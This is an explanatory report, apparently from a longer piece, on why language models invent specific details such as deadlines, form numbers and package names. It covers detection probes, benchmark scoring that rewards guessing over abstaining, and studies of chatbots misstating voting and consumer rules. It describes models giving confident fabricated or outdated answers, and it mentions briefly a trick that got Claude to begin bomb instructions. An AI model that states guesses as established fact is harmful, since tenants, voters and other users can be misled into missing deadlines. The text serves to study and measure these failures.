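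The hallucination rate on theoretically impossible requests, such as one for an algorithm that breaks a proven limit, fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. It fell only from 88% to 61% on requests involving plausible but non-existent packages and features. A model can learn to recognise a famous impossibility from the many texts that discuss it, but whether somebody has published a package under a certain name is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Wording also affected the rate, which was 64% when the request was for an example for "our internal docs" and 43% when it came from someone learning the language.

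A question about a little-known housing board's real rule resembles the niche questions in HalluHard, because the board exists. The board's name also probably combines a familiar place with familiar words such as "housing" and "board". Form HB-7 is more like the fictional package, because nothing about the name looks wrong and only the board's own list of forms could show that it doesn't exist. The tenant should therefore expect more guessing than the abstention rates on wholly invented artworks suggest. This is an inference, since none of these studies asked about appeal deadlines or official forms.

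### How one invention leads to others

An invented detail makes further inventions more likely, because the model continues its own text as it would any other text. When asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional npm package, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. Dasu and colleagues report that 16 of the 17 models answered the same request as if the package existed. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in their study, attributed another fictional package to Microsoft. That attribution would reassure a developer who might otherwise have checked whether the package was real.

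Once the model has written "form HB-7" in the tenant's answer, it is likely to continue with where to download the form and which part to fill in, because few texts introduce a form and then add that it may not exist.

A model is also unlikely to change course in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic saw this when a trick got Claude to start giving instructions for making a bomb. Features that favour grammar and consistency pushed Claude to finish the sentence, and it refused only when it began the next one. If invented facts work the same way, a model that has written "you must appeal within" will almost certainly supply a number.

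An invented detail can also reappear in later answers, because the model receives the whole conversation again with each new question. In HalluHard's conversations about research, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. Fan and colleagues think the models are building on their own earlier mistakes. A tenant who asks "Where do I get form HB-7?" makes this more likely, because the question presupposes that the invented form exists.

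### Reading the signal with a probe

If activations differ when a model invents a detail, software can use them to flag the detail as it appears. A probe is a small classifier that does this. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to examples labelled as true or false.

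A single feature can serve as a crude probe. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about unknown or undisclosed things. Its activation just before the model began its answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

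In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They first had models write answers full of specific details. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then labelled each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team treated the last two labels as hallucinations and applied each detail's label to every token in it.

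The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

Often only part of a labelled detail is wrong, as may be the case with the "02" in "born in 2002". The probe's training therefore starts by using the score of every token and gradually shifts to using only the highest score in each detail. In "within 28 days", a good probe should give "28" the highest score.

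On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. A version of semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers to the same question, reached 0.71 and needed much more computation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network and reports better detection.

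These are good results, but an AUC of 0.87 still means that the probe ranks an invented detail below a real one 13% of the time. The labels also measure whether the web supports a detail, not whether the model learned it. If a model guesses "28 days" and the board's website confirms it, the detail is labeled "supported", and the probe learns to accept a lucky guess. If the model has learned a correct rule that is no longer online, the rule is labeled a hallucination.

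The tenant can't run a probe on a commercial chatbot whose activations are private, but the company that runs it can. Obeso and colleagues show that a system could use the probe's scores to abstain when the risk of hallucination is high. They also found that a probe on one model can detect hallucinations in text generated by another. An outsider could pass a chatbot's answer through an open model and read the activations there, though the open model may have even less information about the board.

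It is less clear how well probes transfer to new subjects. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions and detected wrong answers in mathematics, but those trained only on short answers did worse on long ones. The legal questions in the training prompts were about landmark court cases, which are much better documented than a housing board's appeals. In Brzezinka's tests, probes for familiar names transferred well between athletes, writers and musicians but less well to cities. Most of that drop disappeared when the questions about cities and people had the same wording, so a probe's results can depend on how a user phrases a question.

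Wrong answers about familiar names were even harder to detect. For the famous athletes, a probe on the largest Polish model separated correct answers from hallucinations with an AUC of 0.93, but results for the other models were inconsistent.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can also be wrong with high certainty about something it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the ones the model now got wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.

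For each measure, between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Post-training made this worse. In the base version of Mistral, an open model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the chat version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The same high-certainty errors also recurred under a different preamble far more often than expected by chance, so they are not just noise. *HACK* (2025) also finds this kind of error in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

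These errors mean that a tenant who begins with a long account of their family's situation could get a wrong deadline from a model that gives the right one when asked plainly. They are not confabulated specifics, because the model had learned the right answer.

Simhi and colleagues leave aside errors where the model is certain but never learned the right answer. For example, a model might give "28 days" a probability of 0.98 because so many other boards use that limit, and its output would show no uncertainty. A probe might still catch the error if the activations show that the board is unfamiliar. If the board is well known and only its time limit is missing from the training data, that sign may also be absent.

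## Why training and grading favour an exact answer

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of them said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

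Gaps in the training data explain why a model can only guess at such details, but not why it gives the guess to the user. Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers judge their models mostly by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining.

### Guessing when errors cost nothing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers being correct. If there are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, then at least one must have some chance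 of being correct.

Suppose a test asks two models for the appeal deadlines of 100 housing boards, 40 of which allow 28 days. Neither model's training data included these deadlines, but a model that always answers "28 days" scores 40%, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero.

Post-training makes rewarded answers more likely, so using the same marking as the reward would have a similar effect. "28 days" would be rewarded on 40 of the 100 questions, and "I don't know" on none. Training would push the model towards "28 days" for every board, including the 60 where it is wrong.

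Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential evaluations from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, gives a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty the same score. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions, ranks models by accuracy but also measures how well their stated confidence matches their results. That second measure doesn't detect invention, because a model that invented a wrong answer to every question and gave each a confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated, and its users might ignore the warnings.

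Even WildBench, which uses language models to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale, may favour guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know this board's time limit" could therefore score below "28 days, on form HB-7". Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording and don't report how the graders scored abstentions. They also cite findings that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. If developers used such a grader's scores as rewards, training would favour long, detailed answers even when the details were invented.

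Some tests do reward abstention. The Bias Benchmark for QA has many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, such as which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, includes the benchmark on its safety leaderboard but not on the capabilities leaderboard, which its website lists first.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also criticizes every major evaluation dataset for not penalizing errors. It argues that this gives models and the companies that train them a reason to attempt every question. It says attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding new features, but not when the user wants a fact.

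It is harder to prove that test scores affect a chatbot's behaviour. In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by test scores, and so tend to keep methods that produce more guessing. This is plausible, but they did not test it by developing the same model under two kinds of marking.

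### What a penalty changes

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one still earns one point, and abstaining still earns zero. A guess with a chance p of being right has an average score of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the guessing threshold. The next table works it out for four penalties and shows what two guesses would score on average.

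| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Score of a guess with a 40% chance | Score of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The model that gave "28" a probability of 0.4 should answer the tenant if wrong answers carry no penalty, and abstain if they lose more than two-thirds of a point. A tester can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

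The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. A tenant who is given too late a deadline can lose the chance to appeal, so a penalty of 9 for that error seems more reasonable than a penalty of 1.

Kalai and colleagues showed how much the marking matters by running two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions with short, exact answers. For example, one question is about the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They ran each model on the test twice, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

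| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher in the first comparison, although it makes more than three times as many errors. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so a program that refused every question would score higher than either. Earlier figures in OpenAI's post differ somewhat but have the same pattern. The model OpenAI calls GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% correct and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% correct and 75% wrong.

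When GPT-5-mini was told to guess in the second run, it got another 5.8% of the questions right and another 55.9% wrong, or nearly ten new errors for each new correct answer. Most of its abstentions had therefore avoided an error. A tenant would presumably give up the few extra correct answers to avoid so many wrong ones, but accuracy rankings reflect only the lost 5.8%.

### Telling the model what an error costs

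Testers have traditionally penalised errors when marking answers, without telling the model what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, test questions that state how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. A question might end with a note that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Students also respond to scoring rules, guessing more in exams where they know that blanks and errors both score zero than they do in ordinary conversation.

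An open rubric lets a tester measure how much a model knows separately from how well it adjusts its guessing. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the instructions told it to guess, which suggests that ordinary marking had been penalising it for caution. With open rubrics, a simple check that compares two answers to the same question also no longer lowered the models' accuracy scores.

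The models adjusted too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They kept answering when their real chance of being right was well below the threshold. A stated threshold works only if the model can estimate that chance. Making the estimate need not take much knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in OpenAI's post with a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

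The main objection to open rubrics is that real users don't state penalties. A model might learn to abstain when a question mentions scoring and still guess in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated rubrics are closer to ordinary use. If testers could agree on how bad each error is, such tests could also measure whether a model treats a wrong lift capacity as worse than a wrong acronym without being told to.

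The company or charity behind a chatbot can partly get round this problem by writing standing instructions that the model receives with every question. A housing advice service could tell its chatbot to give a deadline only if the deadline is at least 90% likely to be right. Given the results with penalties of 3 and 9, the service should expect the chatbot to break this rule fairly often.

Developers' own rules give models little help with the threshold. The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's post adds that, under the Model Spec, it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to confidently give information that may be incorrect. In the tenant's case, a good clarifying question would be what the refusal letter says about appeals. The ranking rules out marking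 errors and abstentions alike, but it allows any penalty for errors above zero. A model that answers when it is 2% sure could follow it as well as one that waits until it is 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a more definite standard, at least for testing. Its "net score" gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not right for every question. It seems far too low for an appeal deadline.

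### Exact answers and vague ones

A model that is unsure of the deadline can say "about a month" or "a few weeks" instead of "28 days" or "I don't know". Such estimates differ in grain size, which is how exact they are. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster describe choosing between them as a trade-off, since a coarse estimate is more likely to be accurate but is less informative. They examined this in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference.

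People who know little tend to favour an exact answer over one they are confident is right. In the model that Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) tested, people want to be confident enough that their answer is right, and they also want it to be informative enough to be worth giving. People with moderate or good knowledge can find a level of precision that satisfies both aims, but when people know little, any answer they are confident in is too vague to be useful. Participants could make their answers as vague as they liked, but they often gave answers that were too exact for their own standard of confidence, particularly when they knew little. They could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

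Psychologists usually treat such exactness as overconfidence, but Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue in a forum post that this is too hasty, because a sensible guess has to be narrow enough to be informative. If someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump" but less informative. This seems a fair defence of a guess between friends who both know it is a guess, but the tenant has no way of knowing that "28 days" is one. Foster (1997), again writing with Yaniv, proposes that researchers judge estimates as communication between the people who produce them and the people who use them for decisions. By that standard, an exact guess that looks like an established rule is a poor answer even if the guess was sensible.

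Language models also tend to be more exact than their knowledge justifies. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers when a model is asked for Barack Obama's date of birth, but that standard tests compare its answer with references at a single level of exactness. The paper adds coarser correct answers to an existing question set and scores each response for accuracy and informativeness. With the usual ways of generating text, models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong.

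The paper also tests DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), a method that combines several responses into one answer meant to be only as exact as the model's uncertainty allows. If the tenant's model produced "28 days", "30 days" and "21 days", a suitable combined answer would be "three to four weeks or so". When answers were scored at several levels of exactness, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare subjects. Some gain is expected because coarse answers are easier to get right, but the result suggests that models often have partial knowledge that an exact answer leaves out.

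The choice of grain size depends on how answers are marked, as the tenant's case shows. The next table uses the earlier made-up probabilities of 0.4 for 28 days, 0.3 for 30, 0.2 for 14 and 0.1 for 21. It also assumes an even chance that the limit runs from the date on the letter. The credit for each grain size is made up too.

| Answer | Chance that it is true | Credit if true | Average score if only an exact answer counts | Average score with partial credit | Average score with partial credit and a penalty of 1 |
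|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "28 days from the date on the letter" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| "About a month" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| "Between two weeks and a month" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The exact answer scores highest only if less precise answers earn no credit. Partial credit makes "about a month" the best answer, and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers makes the vaguest answer the best. The amount of credit also matters, because if every true statement earned full credit, a model could get a perfect score with a useless answer such as "there may be a time limit".

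A model can also give the tenant an exact date to act by without claiming to know the rule. It could say "the limit may be as short as two weeks, so appeal within 14 days of the date on the letter unless the letter gives another limit." This would be safe in every case, because all four possible limits in the example are at least 14 days and appealing early does no harm. The approach doesn't work for form numbers, where no guess is safer than another and the model can only tell the tenant to ask the board.

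### How often current models guess

One widely used measure of guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that covers law, health, business and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Their employer, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy, and its main index now uses 3,000. The models answer without tools such as web search.

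Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for the test's hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. This is close to how often the model guesses when it doesn't know, but it leaves out lucky guesses and includes falsehoods the model learned from its training data.

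The rates differ widely between leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at their highest effort setting. The figures in the next table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier. The last three columns are approximate and derived from the accuracy and overall scores it reports.

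| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 | Partial or no answer, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

About 79% of Claude's full answers are correct, so its 50% hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that are wrong. The share of correct full answers is 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon. Claude also gets more questions right than either Gemini model. A user who can easily check every answer might prefer Claude. Argon would be safer for other users, though it fails to give a full answer about half the time.

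An earlier comparison on the original test shows more clearly how abstaining can lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, against 63% and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon's accuracy was also 5 points lower than that of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The test's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones (a penalty of 1), was almost equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Astra leads by 13 points if there is no penalty, but Argon leads by about 28 to 6 if the penalty is 3. Which model is better for the tenant therefore depends on how much harm a wrong deadline would do.

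A model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% was far below the 92% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy did not fall. But the two models also differ in many other ways, so greater knowledge may have made up for some of the correct answers lost by abstaining more often.

The rates have not fallen steadily either. On the current version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November. Google's rate rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, though Carbon also got ten more questions per hundred right and only two or three more wrong. That change is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which it might well do if it leads someone to miss an appeal.

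Some leaderboards now penalise wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra guess on this test raises the index only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which counts only correct answers, so any guess on it is still worth making.

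## What tests with web search find about deadlines and rules

A chatbot that can search the web does not have to recall the housing board's time limit. It can find the board's page and copy the limit into its answer. The models in AA-Omniscience had no such help, so a chatbot with search should do better than they did. But search replaces one hard task, remembering a number, with several easier ones, and the chatbot has to get all of them right:

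1. It has to search. Many chatbots leave this decision to the model, and a model that doesn't search has only its training to go on.
2. It has to find the rule. The board may publish its time limit only in a leaflet that the search software can't read.
3. It has to pick the right place. The housing board in the next county may have a clearer page about appeals.
4. It has to pick the right year. The board's old page may still be online, with the 28-day limit that the board has since cut to 14.
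5. It has to report the rule with its conditions. If the page allows 14 days for most tenants and 28 for those who were ill, the answer may keep only the 28.

Most of the tests relevant to these steps are about voting in the United States. Voting is a fairly easy subject for a search tool because official websites, charities and newspapers all explain the rules, whereas few people write about a single housing board's appeals.

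### How often chatbots get voting rules wrong

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, tested six models on the voting rules of ten US states. In mid-June 2026, the team asked each model 15 ordinary questions about each state, with web search switched on. Seven questions were much the same for every state, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and the other eight concerned the state's own rules or recent changes to them. The team asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language.

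The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including the relevant deadlines and exceptions. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible errors. Seven analysts then classified each chatbot answer.

| Class | What it covers | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Current, and complete for what the question asks | 71% |
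| Incomplete or unclear | The core is correct, but a voter who follows it could still miss a deadline or a required step | 16% |
| Outdated | Gives a past election's details or a superseded law as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the official rule, presents a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

The last three classes make up 29% of the answers after rounding. About 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and de la Fuente and colleagues consider these the answers that could seriously mislead a voter.

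The 6% of answers classed as inaccurate include misread and oversimplified rules as well as invented ones. The team did not count inventions separately, so the share of answers with an invented rule is probably lower. Even a single error can be hard to classify. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. It may have invented the date, or it may have changed the year and kept the day from 2025, when Election Day was 4 November.

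OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers, and in 36 answers it treated 2025 as the current election year. All six models did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete. Omissions caused about two-thirds of that drop, because Spanish speakers more often got the right basic rule without the exceptions or details they needed to act on it.

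The team chose the ten states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits, so these figures describe a hard set of states. Each model answered each question only once in each language, so a second run could change the ranking of models with similar scores. The team reached five of the six models through developer interfaces (APIs), which may lack some of the safeguards in the public apps.

A later test found a similar error rate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of research for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later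 than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with its web answers and found them similar, which somewhat weakens the same objection to ISD's test.

British results look worse. The think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included a wrong date for election day, wrong information about whether voters need ID, an invented candidate and two made-up scandals, so the figure covers more than procedural rules.

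### Old rules that are still easy to find

One of ISD's Arizona questions was how long voters have to fix a postal ballot if their signature doesn't match. In 2026 they had five calendar days after Election Day. Every model except Gemini gave an older limit of five business days in at least one language. Election Day was a Tuesday, so the real limit ended on Sunday 8 November and the older one would have ended on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who relied on the older limit could have been two days late.

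Arizona's legislature had replaced the old limit only for the elections from 2024 to 2026, which may have made the change easy to miss. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models lacked easy-to-find, up-to-date pages on Arizona, because all six did fairly badly there and none got above 70%. But accuracy ranged from 27% to 87% in North Carolina and from 30% to 83% in Ohio. If one model can find and explain a state's rules and another can't, the failure is more likely due to the model's ability than to what is on the web. This inference seems reasonable, though each percentage is based on only about 30 answers.

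The models missed changes made by court rulings as well as by new laws. Each of the six models wrongly stated, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the voter had left out or miswritten the date on the envelope. A court had ended that practice in 2025. This error does little harm, since voters who believe it will just date the envelope more carefully. The models also often stated that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although since 2024 any adult US citizen can be one. That error could do more harm, because someone who knew no registered voters there might give up on voting.

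Outdated rules like these can be harder to catch than inventions because a user who checks an old deadline may find an old page that confirms it, whereas following a link to check an invented form will turn up nothing.

Both kinds of error appeared in a January 2024 test of five models, which Burke (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Nevada has allowed voter registration on Election Day since 2019, but four of the five models gave deadlines weeks earlier. Llama 2, an older Meta model, invented a service called "Vote by Text" that would let Californians vote by text message. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the testers' own account, reports that a majority of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The models of 2026 did far better, though the questions and the marking were different.

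In 2026, Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked five free AI tools 15 questions about personal finance. When asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. It also described a savings product that was entirely confabulated, not just out of date.

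Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. OpenAI replied that its own tests of ChatGPT with search enabled gave different results, so some of ChatGPT's errors may have come from not searching.

### Rules that apply to somebody else

Which? also asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning that the user was in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about any condition from at least the past two to five years, so a British traveller who followed the answer might leave out a relevant condition.

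The chatbots had found a real rule, and perhaps reported it correctly, but it was for the wrong country. ISD's test could hardly detect such errors, because nearly all its questions named the state and, for the five models it reached by API, its software set each query's location to that state. Real users often leave out their location. If a tenant asks "How do I appeal a housing transfer refusal?", nothing in the question directs the search tool to this board's page rather than another's.

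AI tools can also cite a rule from the right country that doesn't cover the user. In an earlier test from September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools about a customer's rights when broadband is slower than promised. Some British providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without penalty if they don't get the promised speed. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that the code is voluntary, and the last two also claimed that customers could leave any contract free of charge. ChatGPT also said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen countries. It is mandatory only for travellers who need a visa, and UK residents don't need one.

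### Conditions that disappear from the answer

The broadband answers left out the condition that decides whether the customer can leave. ISD found the same problem in answers about postal voting in Utah, mostly when the question didn't ask about the rule directly. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the voter's signature. When the question was specifically about leaving out the number, 10 of the 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Three other questions were about postal voting more generally. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of the 9 explained what happens without them.

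Most of the models could find the exception, but they tended to report it only when the question pointed to it. A tenant who asks "Can I still appeal if I was in hospital?" is more likely to be told about late appeals than one who only asks how to appeal.

Chatbots also turn conditional rules into simple ones. When chatbots were asked whether people in Ohio who had missed the deadline for updating their address could still vote, seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. Many sent the voter to the wrong polling place or overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot at the wrong location. Officials set a provisional ballot aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. In the 2025 Which? test, Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight. In another travel answer, Copilot listed Which?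 as a source but ignored the advice on its page.

Good sources therefore don't guarantee a good answer. Government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations in its answers to ISD's ordinary questions but only 38% of Gemini's, and Gemini cited about three times as many sources. Yet these were the two most accurate models. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and the number or type of citations, except when an answer had none, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. An answer without links deserves more suspicion, but links alone are weak evidence that the rule is right.

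### Why another test found no errors

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports a much better result. In September and October 2025, the American non-profit found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google AI Overviews and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. When it tested both again in January and February 2026, it found no factual errors in 402 responses. ISD began its test only four months later, so the difference has more to do with what the two groups tested and how they marked the answers than with the dates.

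| | States United, early 2026 | ISD, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | ChatGPT and Google AI Overviews | Six models, four of them much less accurate than the best two |
| States | Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania | Ten, partly chosen for recent changes in the rules |
| A typical question | "When is the primary election in Michigan?" | How long a voter has to fix a signature that doesn't match |
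| What counts as an error | A factual claim that official state websites contradict | Also an omission that could stop somebody from voting |

Differences in scoring explain the largest part of the gap. States United recorded omissions separately, so its results should be compared with the 12% of ISD's answers that were outdated or inaccurate, not the 29%. The questions probably explain much of the rest. Both studies asked about Arizona and Pennsylvania, but States United didn't ask about mismatched signatures or undated envelopes, where the models ISD tested went wrong most often. The date of a general election, by contrast, is the same across a state and appears on thousands of pages.

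Some of the 402 responses also made almost no claims that could be wrong. Around 2 February 2026, Google began to answer many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. All 79 responses from one of States United's two Google set-ups had this form, as did a substantial share of those from the other. A list of links can't misstate a deadline, and it may even be better for a cautious user because it sends them to the sources. But it doesn't show whether Google's model would have reported the rule correctly.

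The fall from about 7% or 8% to zero is encouraging but hard to read as a trend. The earlier round covered six states and asked only three questions, about how to register and the dates of the primary and general elections. The later round dropped three of those states, where some of the earlier errors may have occurred, and added questions on candidates, polling places and postal voting.

States United warns against reading too much into the zero. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall, but in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place. According to States United, this is because a chatbot that doesn't know the user's address can only refer them to the official lookup tool. The tenant also needs a referral, to the refusal letter or the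 board itself, but an answer of "28 days" looks complete, so the model may be less likely to add one.

### False rules that the user supplies

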